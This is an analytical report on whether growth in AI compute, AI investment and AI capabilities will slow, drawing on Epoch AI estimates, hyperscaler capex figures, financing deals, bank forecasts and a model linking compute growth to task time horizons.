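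It is even harder to tell whether growth in the compute used for training runs has slowed. The largest run that Epoch AI could identify in 2026 was still Grok 4's. If the largest runs had kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they would now use almost ten times as much compute, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. No developer has disclosed such a run, but leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. The hardware would allow one, since all of Colossus 2 could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed. If the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, developers probably chose to use their chips for something else.

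### How leading developers outgrew the industry

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

No developer can outgrow the whole industry for ever. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep doing so. Suppose the two companies together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is

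20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in ln 2/ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, and reaches 84 per cent after five years. From then on, the two can grow only about as fast as the industry that supplies them.

The unused share of the world's compute, or headroom, could run out sooner than that. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation, assuming chips take three months to install. The world's stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, not 3-fold. The table shows how many years from the end of 2025 each group would take to use all the world's AI compute if its own compute quadrupled every year.

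| Group | Starting share | If the world's stock grows 3× a year | If it grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |
| Five leading developers | 38% | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

These are outer limits, because other users will not give up all their chips. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use its Gemini models. Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. But the five developers may not all be able to quadruple their compute every year. OpenAI plans to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold.

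AI developers are already competing for existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gives Anthropic more compute but adds nothing to the five developers' combined compute. The hourly price of renting a chip has also risen by about 30 per cent this year.

The headroom argument assumes that the world's compute grows at a fixed rate, but OpenAI and Anthropic could raise total chip production if they pay enough. Once they used most of the world's compute, however, quadrupling it annually would require the industry to more than double its spending each year, even with better chips. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect leading developers' compute growth to slow by about 2030, but it does not imply that growth will stop.

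### Longer lead times

Larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated the lead times that a developer faces at different levels of investment in compute.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
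| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A constant lead time does not slow growth if companies order far enough ahead. Growth does slow if lead times keep lengthening and investors want to see results before paying for the next stage. Epoch AI argued that investors would increase their investment tenfold, judge the returns and then decide again, rather than risk a thousandfold increase at once. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so each decision comes later than it would if lead times stayed constant.

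When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the lengthening delays it would get there around 2035, growing by an average of only 1.5-fold a year.

So far, companies have moved faster than this model predicts. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025. The article predicted Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI now estimates. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, as the table suggests, but companies have started many at once without waiting to see what earlier ones earned. Epoch AI also acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

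Chip makers have so far met most of the demand with factories they already had or had planned, so the longest delays in the table are still to come. A new factory ordered today would open around 2031. Lead times limit how fast compute can grow, but not how much there can eventually be.

### Electricity

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice New York City's average electricity use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double that, to more than 20 gigawatts.

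Power use grows more slowly than compute because chips are becoming more efficient. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power capacity has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year while computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold, so the largest sites get about 40 per cent more computing from each watt every year.

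Even with that improvement, sustaining current growth would take far more electricity. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency improves by 43 per cent a year, power demand will grow 1.8-fold a year, from 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 400 at the end of 2030. That is 80 times New York City's average use. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, so utilities would have to start building most of the new capacity almost immediately.

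The grid connection of an existing data centre caps its compute unless the owner installs more efficient chips. For the industry, electricity limits how fast compute can grow rather than the total amount, because companies can build more power plants or move to places with spare power. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continued. There may be no single location that can supply that much, but developers can link several campuses for one training run. So far they have rarely done so.

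### Packaging, memory and factories

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The logic chip does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, quickly supplies it with data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a process that TSMC calls CoWoS. A shortage of any one input can hold up production.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The bottleneck eased because TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put that capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

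Memory then became the bottleneck. In 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, so they can hardly get more by outbidding other customers. Part of their increase in 2025 was also a one-time gain, because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to China in December 2024 alone, shortly before the controls closed that market.

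New chips also need more memory than old ones. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the roughly $30 billion increase in the four companies' spending on components in 2025. All three major HBM makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

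Logic chips are the component with the most room to grow. AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic production in 2025, while most of the rest went to phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI companies can pay more than phone makers, so for a while they can expand without new factories. If their demand for wafers doubled every year and total production stayed the same, they would be using nearly all of it after three years. In practice it would take longer, because TSMC is expanding and newer designs get more computing from each wafer.

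Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues more broadly that AI was able to grow quickly after 2022 because chip manufacturing was already an enormous industry, so AI companies could draw on capacity that others had built. They have now used up that reserve in packaging and memory, and are beginning to use it up in logic.

These components limit how fast chip sales can grow, but they don't permanently limit the level of compute, since manufacturers can build more factories. Packaging shows that a bottleneck can ease in about a year when the supplier only has to add production lines. A shortage of leading-edge logic would last longer, because a new factory takes four to five years.

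### How long a training run should last

Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But to finish by a given date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Beyond some length, a shorter run that starts later will produce a better model.

Suppose better chips and methods raise effective compute at a continuous rate g, and the developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. A run that starts d years before then yields effective compute proportional to

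d × e^(−gd)

The first factor is the extra training time, and the second is the progress the developer misses by starting early. Their product is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years (8.6 months). On current trends, leading developers will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

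The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain figure in the calculation. If algorithms improved by a factor of 10 a year, as Ho guesses, the best length would be 4.6 months, and many developers might already have reached it. With Gundlach's factor of 1.6, it would be almost 16 months.

Unlike the other constraints, this one sets a hard limit, but only on how long a run can last. Developers can still increase a run's compute by using more chips. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth will fall to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer. When developers' share of the world's chips also stops rising, growth will probably fall to the chip industry's rate, currently 2.5-fold a year. The doubling time of training compute would then have risen from 5.2 months to 6.5 and finally to nine, even if the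 chip industry's growth never slowed.

Developers can delay the last step by using a larger share of their existing compute for training. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, and most of the research half goes to experiments rather than final training runs. But each chip it moves to a training run is unavailable for experiments or paying customers.

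### More work from the same chips

Raw operations per second understate how much more useful AI chips have become. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory per second, matters because a model that writes text one token at a time has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly. Chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating, so faster memory raises output even if the number of operations per second stays the same. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

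Connections between chips have also improved. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system links 72 chips closely enough to share the work of running one large model. Nvidia reports that the system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. This is the manufacturer's best result, for one model at one required speed, and it includes gains from newer software and shorter number formats. The 4.6-fold increase for the world's total stock is a better guide to the average gain.

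Faster inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating attempts. This partly offsets the slowdown in raw compute for reinforcement learning, but it helps pre-training much less.

The extra gain may not last. Capacity to run agents grew 1.8 times as much as raw compute in a year when customers were replacing older servers with closely connected systems. Once these systems make up most of the stock, capacity to run agents will keep growing that much faster than raw compute only if the next generations bring another improvement of the same size.

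### Slower growth without a physical ceiling

The physical evidence fits a gradual slowdown that could end in a plateau, but it does not show that a plateau is near. Training compute will probably slow first, as runs reach their best length and leading developers run out of room to expand. Shortages of memory, electricity and eventually chip factories could then slow the whole industry. Because these limits take effect at different times and companies can relieve most of them by building more, growth is more likely to slow over several years than to stop all at once.

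None of these limits would make compute collapse. US utilities and telecom companies cut back because they had built more than customers wanted, while AI companies are short of chips. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If investment does collapse, it will probably be because buyers can no longer afford compute or no longer expect it to make money.

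## Can AI investment keep growing at this rate?

AI investment cannot grow by 70 per cent a year for much longer. At that rate it would reach 10 per cent of world output in under five years, and the companies paying for it would run short of money sooner. Most forecasters expect spending to grow rapidly again in 2027, then stay roughly flat from 2028. None of the main forecasts predicts a collapse, but companies increasingly rely on lenders and shareholders, who could change their minds quickly.

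### What the largest companies spend

The table shows the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first two figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The third is the guidance the companies gave investors in October 2026, compiled by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The shares assume US GDP of about $29 trillion, $31 trillion and $32 trillion, and world output of $111 trillion, $117 trillion and $124 trillion.

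| Year | Capex | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026 (expected) | $720–740 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The US shares are slightly too high as a measure of the boom's weight in the American economy, because the companies also build abroad.

Other recent totals for 2026 range from $650 billion to $957 billion, partly because analysts include different companies. The investment bank JPMorgan gives the lowest, according to Fortune (2026). The research firm TrendForce gives the highest, which adds Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds only Oracle and projects $770 billion by extending the past trend.

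Accounting rules also change the totals. With a finance lease, a company gets equipment now and pays for it over several years, and only some companies count this as capex. For the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), but its cash spending was $39.4 billion (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*). Microsoft also lowered its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion by reclassifying some data centre leases, without changing its investment plans (Platformonomics, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

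IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* puts AI's share of this spending at roughly 75 per cent. The rest includes Amazon's warehouses and delivery trucks.

### How soon spending would reach a ceiling

AI capex, including that of smaller companies, is approaching $1 trillion a year. The table shows how long it would take to grow from there to 5 per cent ($6.2 trillion) and 10 per cent ($12.4 trillion) of today's world output.

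| Growth per year | Years to 5% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 11.3 |

If spending grew by 70 per cent a year from the end of 2026, it would pass 5 per cent of world output in 2030 and 10 per cent in 2031. If world output also grew by 5 per cent a year, each date would be only about five months later.

Neither share is a strict limit, but both would be extraordinary. Investment of all kinds, including housing and power stations, is about a quarter of world output, so AI at 10 per cent of output would take two-fifths of that investment. British railway investment peaked at 7.3 per cent of GDP, in one country and for a single year. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a Brookings Institution paper's estimate that AI infrastructure could average 3.63 per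 cent of US GDP through 2032, a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms. Yet the paper's central case is $10.3 trillion over eight years, or about $1.3 trillion a year, which is not much more than current spending.

Only much faster economic growth could remove this ceiling. If AI systems took over a large part of the world's work, output might rise fast enough to support such spending, but investors would have to provide the money before they saw the result.

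### Capex has caught up with cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for AI out of the cash their other businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70 per cent a year since mid-2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23 per cent a year. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter. Free cash flow, which is what remains of operating cash flow after capex, would then be zero.

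The results for that quarter roughly matched the projection. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies' combined free cash flow over 12 months had dropped to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's trends had put Alphabet's free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 and Meta's in late 2027. A single quarter can mislead, though, and Alphabet's shortfall of $9 billion, its second in a row, also reflected a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale.

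A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, each $1 trillion spent this way lowers profits by about $125 billion a year. That cost continues for years even if the company stops building.

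One widely cited warning is based on a higher estimate of the cost. The research firm BCA Research calculated that the five companies' plans to add $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030 would bring $400 billion of depreciation a year, more than their combined profits in 2025 (IEEE ComSoc, 2025). This estimate assumes that the assets lose 20 per cent of their value each year, a faster rate than Alphabet uses in its accounts, and it compares future costs with past profits. But the estimate would be closer to the truth if new chips made old ones obsolete within five years.

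### Why finance favours a plateau

JPMorgan expected hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027, according to Fortune. In November the bank forecast $1.4 trillion of AI capital spending for that year. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much outside money AI would need. The table is in trillions of dollars and assumes cash flow keeps growing by 23 per cent a year.

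| Year | Operating cash flow | Gap if capex grows 70% a year | Gap if capex stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2028 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2029 | 1.4 | 2.7 | less than 0.1 |

The gap for 2027 looks manageable. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), which compares bank forecasts, reports that JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion from high-grade bonds that year, up from $368 billion in 2026, plus about $90 billion to $100 billion from riskier loans and securities backed by AI assets. But JPMorgan also considers the debt market close to its capacity, and another year of 70 per cent growth would require more than twice as much outside money. If capex stayed flat, the gap would almost close by 2029. A shortage of finance is therefore likely to end the present growth rate well before spending reaches 5 per cent of world output.

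Companies can also sell shares. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in June 2026, in one of the largest share offerings ever, and Meta was reportedly considering a sale too, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Companies don't have to repay money raised this way, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company afterward and may object if they doubt the returns.

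### Lending against future AI revenue

Frontier developers have little cash, so they persuade others to build data centres for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. When Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was below $9 billion.

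In the largest deal, worth $34.5 billion, a company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee from Broadcom and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5 per cent.

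Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. The deal shows that investors will lend on a large scale, some of them without a guarantee. But most of the money depended on Broadcom's guarantee, and Broadcom's business depends on AI spending. If developers' revenue fell short, Broadcom would lose money on the guarantee just as its chip sales were falling.

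The Information took the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck, when it introduced a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Both views could be right, since these companies lack the hyperscalers' profits and must borrow on worse terms.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Rapid revenue growth has given lenders good reason for optimism. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months, then took about four months to double again.

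Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is also rising, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Dividing revenue by compute spending shows how much of that spending customers cover.

| | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026, annualised | $65 billion | $40 billion | $1.63 |
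| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $17 billion | $0.76 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion | $0.80 |

For OpenAI, the table combines annual spending with annualised revenue from a single month. It also overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because when customers buy a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic's position has improved greatly, while OpenAI's has hardly changed.

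OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to spend much more. According to SaaStr, OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on compute in 2028, lose $85 billion that year and not break even until after 2030. Anthropic signed compute deals worth $517 billion in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That is eight times its annualised revenue in July, though such contracts usually run for several years.

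### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The table compares the main forecasts by institution. UBS's figures come from Masoni (2026), *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, and the average of analysts' forecasts comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Telecompaper reports TrendForce's figures, and 文 reports the others.

| Issuer | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 |
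|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | up 25% | up 6% |
| Average of analysts | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, November | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion (up 50%) | – |
| TrendForce | Nine companies | over $1.5 trillion (up 60%) | – |
| JPMorgan, November | All AI capex | $1.4 trillion (nearly double) | almost flat from early in the year |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | up 12% |
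| Capital Economics, November | AI investment | slower growth | down about 10% |

UBS, JPMorgan and analysts on average expect a plateau. JPMorgan's longer forecast is also flat. It expects $7 trillion of data centre construction from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is the same as its figure for 2027. Morgan Stanley expects growth to slow sharply but not stop. Only Capital Economics predicts a fall, and its 10 per cent is too small to count as a collapse like that of British railway investment, which fell by 78 per cent.

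Forecasts for 2027 have mostly risen. TrendForce increased its growth forecast from 50 to 60 per cent. *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs raised its forecast from about $1.1 trillion in August to $1.2 trillion by late November. But the research firm Entext expected growth of only about 25 per cent.

News about later years has been less favourable. In October, Oracle told investors that its capital spending would fall in its 2029 financial year. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and Tencent began to assess how much its 2028 AI spending would achieve.

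Past forecasts for the coming year have been too low. In late 2025, analysts' average estimate for the hyperscalers' 2026 capex was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs. By July 2026 it was about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). This is a reason to expect 2027 spending to exceed today's forecasts too. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because companies have already ordered much of the equipment for 2027 but can still change their plans for 2028.

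### The case for a bust

Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics calculated that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify capex of over $1 trillion a year, according to 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026). That is growth of 78 per cent a year for four years. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing much faster than that now, but from a small base. Generative AI as a whole earns nearly $200 billion a year, so it would have to earn almost $2 trillion. Redwood thinks this is possible, but only if AI replaces existing businesses and workers far faster than it has so far.

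Investors have also begun to reward companies for spending less. Oracle's shares rose as much as 13 per cent on the day it promised lower capex and said it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before its 2030 financial year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent the day after it reported record capex, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Slower search growth was probably part of the reason. If investors keep reacting this way, executives could cut spending even while customers want more compute.

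Long-term contracts would delay such cuts but make them more painful. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. Companies might keep building for years after they stopped expecting good returns, as railway companies did. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of finance and a long bust.

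### The case against a bust

The strongest evidence against an imminent bust is that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, up from 43 per cent a quarter earlier, and its finance chief said the company could not meet demand. US telecom companies, by contrast, were building for traffic that had not arrived.

The largest spenders can also absorb heavy losses. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that capital spending was higher relative to depreciation than in the dot-com boom, but that the industry had not yet developed the fragile financing of that period. The five companies in Epoch AI's data are all profitable. A company that borrows to expand a profitable business is safer than a new telecom company with debts and few customers, although its profits protect it less as its borrowing grows.

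Revenue could also keep rising even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt existing ones. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. That revenue would support investment levelling off at a high level, but it might come too late for companies that have to repay their debts sooner.

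Capital Economics expects a 10 per cent fall in AI spending to take only 0.1 percentage points off US growth. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would suffer more (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026).

### Signs that would tell a plateau from a bust

Rental prices for older chips should be among the first to fall in a bust, since customers give up the least efficient chips first. These prices are now rising. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter, and that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 per cent higher. Even without a bust, the rent for an old chip should drop by about a third a year when supply is ample, because new chips offer about 49 per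 cent more performance per dollar each year. A much faster fall would suggest a surplus.

Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9 per cent of the time, and CoreWeave is largely sold out through 2027. But an AI developer can pay its rent with investors' money, so full data centres are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they seem. A slowdown would show up earlier in new orders. Microsoft's new commercial bookings were 12 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year before, even though its revenue was growing.

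Credit conditions have weakened more clearly. In February investors offered to buy nearly five times as many bonds as technology companies were selling, but by July the ratio was below two. By August, technology companies' debt was close to its worst performance relative to other corporate debt since 2001, although the extra interest lenders demanded had risen only slightly. JPMorgan expects most of the money companies raise in 2027 to pay for construction in 2028, so trouble selling bonds that year would be an early sign of a fall in capex.

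Revenue per unit of compute is the best guide to whether the spending can pay for itself. It is probably still rising, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capex levelled off while revenue per unit of compute held steady, customers would be paying enough to sustain spending at that level. If revenue per unit and rental prices both fell sharply, companies would have built more capacity than customers would pay for, and spending would probably collapse.

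## If compute growth slows, do capabilities slow with it?

AI capabilities would probably improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, but not necessarily in proportion. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rule that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Recently, however, horizons have grown much faster than this rule predicts, and AI systems now do much of the routine work of AI research. If they become good enough at research, progress could continue or even accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that they have not reached that point, but it relies on some of the least certain numbers in the field.

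### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y a function of effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how developers improve their algorithms by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last on the same chips.

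When experimental compute grows exponentially, algorithmic efficiency soon does too, at λ/β times the rate. If training and experimental compute grow together, horizons therefore grow in proportion to compute:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The factor ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The table uses these values. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so slowing from 4-fold to 2-fold growth a year halves the rate, from ln 4 to ln 2.

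| Compute growth per year | Example | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 6.8 months |
| 2.5× | Keeping pace with chip sales | 10 months |
| 2× | Half the original rate | 14 months |
| 1.63× | Third year of flat spending | 19 months |

The first row is close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

The theory assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers in a second version and assumed that their number grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, based on OpenAI's staff growth. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Neither version accounts for AI systems that do research themselves.

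### A test on two model families

To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which both include models of several sizes. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and both lines should have the same slope.

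The data points in each group lay close to a straight line. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within groups, and 95 per cent after correcting for the fact that Meta trained its larger models on no more text than its smaller ones. But the largest models fell slightly below the line. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this bend, they projected that the same compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

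This support is limited because it comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The experiment also tests only how training compute affects horizons. It does not test the second equation, in which algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, and which matters more for what happens in a slowdown.

### Month-long tasks in 2033?

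Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, under which its compute would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They projected that models would first complete month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implied. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

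The 2033 date already looks too late. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Two more doublings would bring that to a working month of 167 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a month in mid-2027. Even if each doubling took 14 months from now on, models would reach it in early 2029.

### Compute cannot explain the recent speed-up

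Under the rule, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. Compute at the leading developers has grown only 4- to 5-fold a year. The derivation also depends on horizons and compute both having grown at constant rates. If horizon growth sped up and compute growth did not, something other than compute must have contributed.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most likely cause of the initial speed-up, since developers could at first scale it up cheaply. AI assistance with research probably contributed little at that stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, estimates did not conclusively show that AI made engineers faster. One influential study found that it slowed them down.

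RL explains less of the progress in 2026. If Grok 4 was typical, leading developers had used up most of the cheap growth in RL compute by mid-2025, yet time horizons kept doubling quickly. Better training tasks and longer reasoning probably helped, and AI's growing share of research work may have helped too. To the extent that these were one-time gains, horizon growth should eventually fall back towards the rate that compute growth supports.

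### How much AI research AI systems do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used AI agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

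However, an hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic has published similar figures. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites the company's claim in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code it merged. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. They also report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

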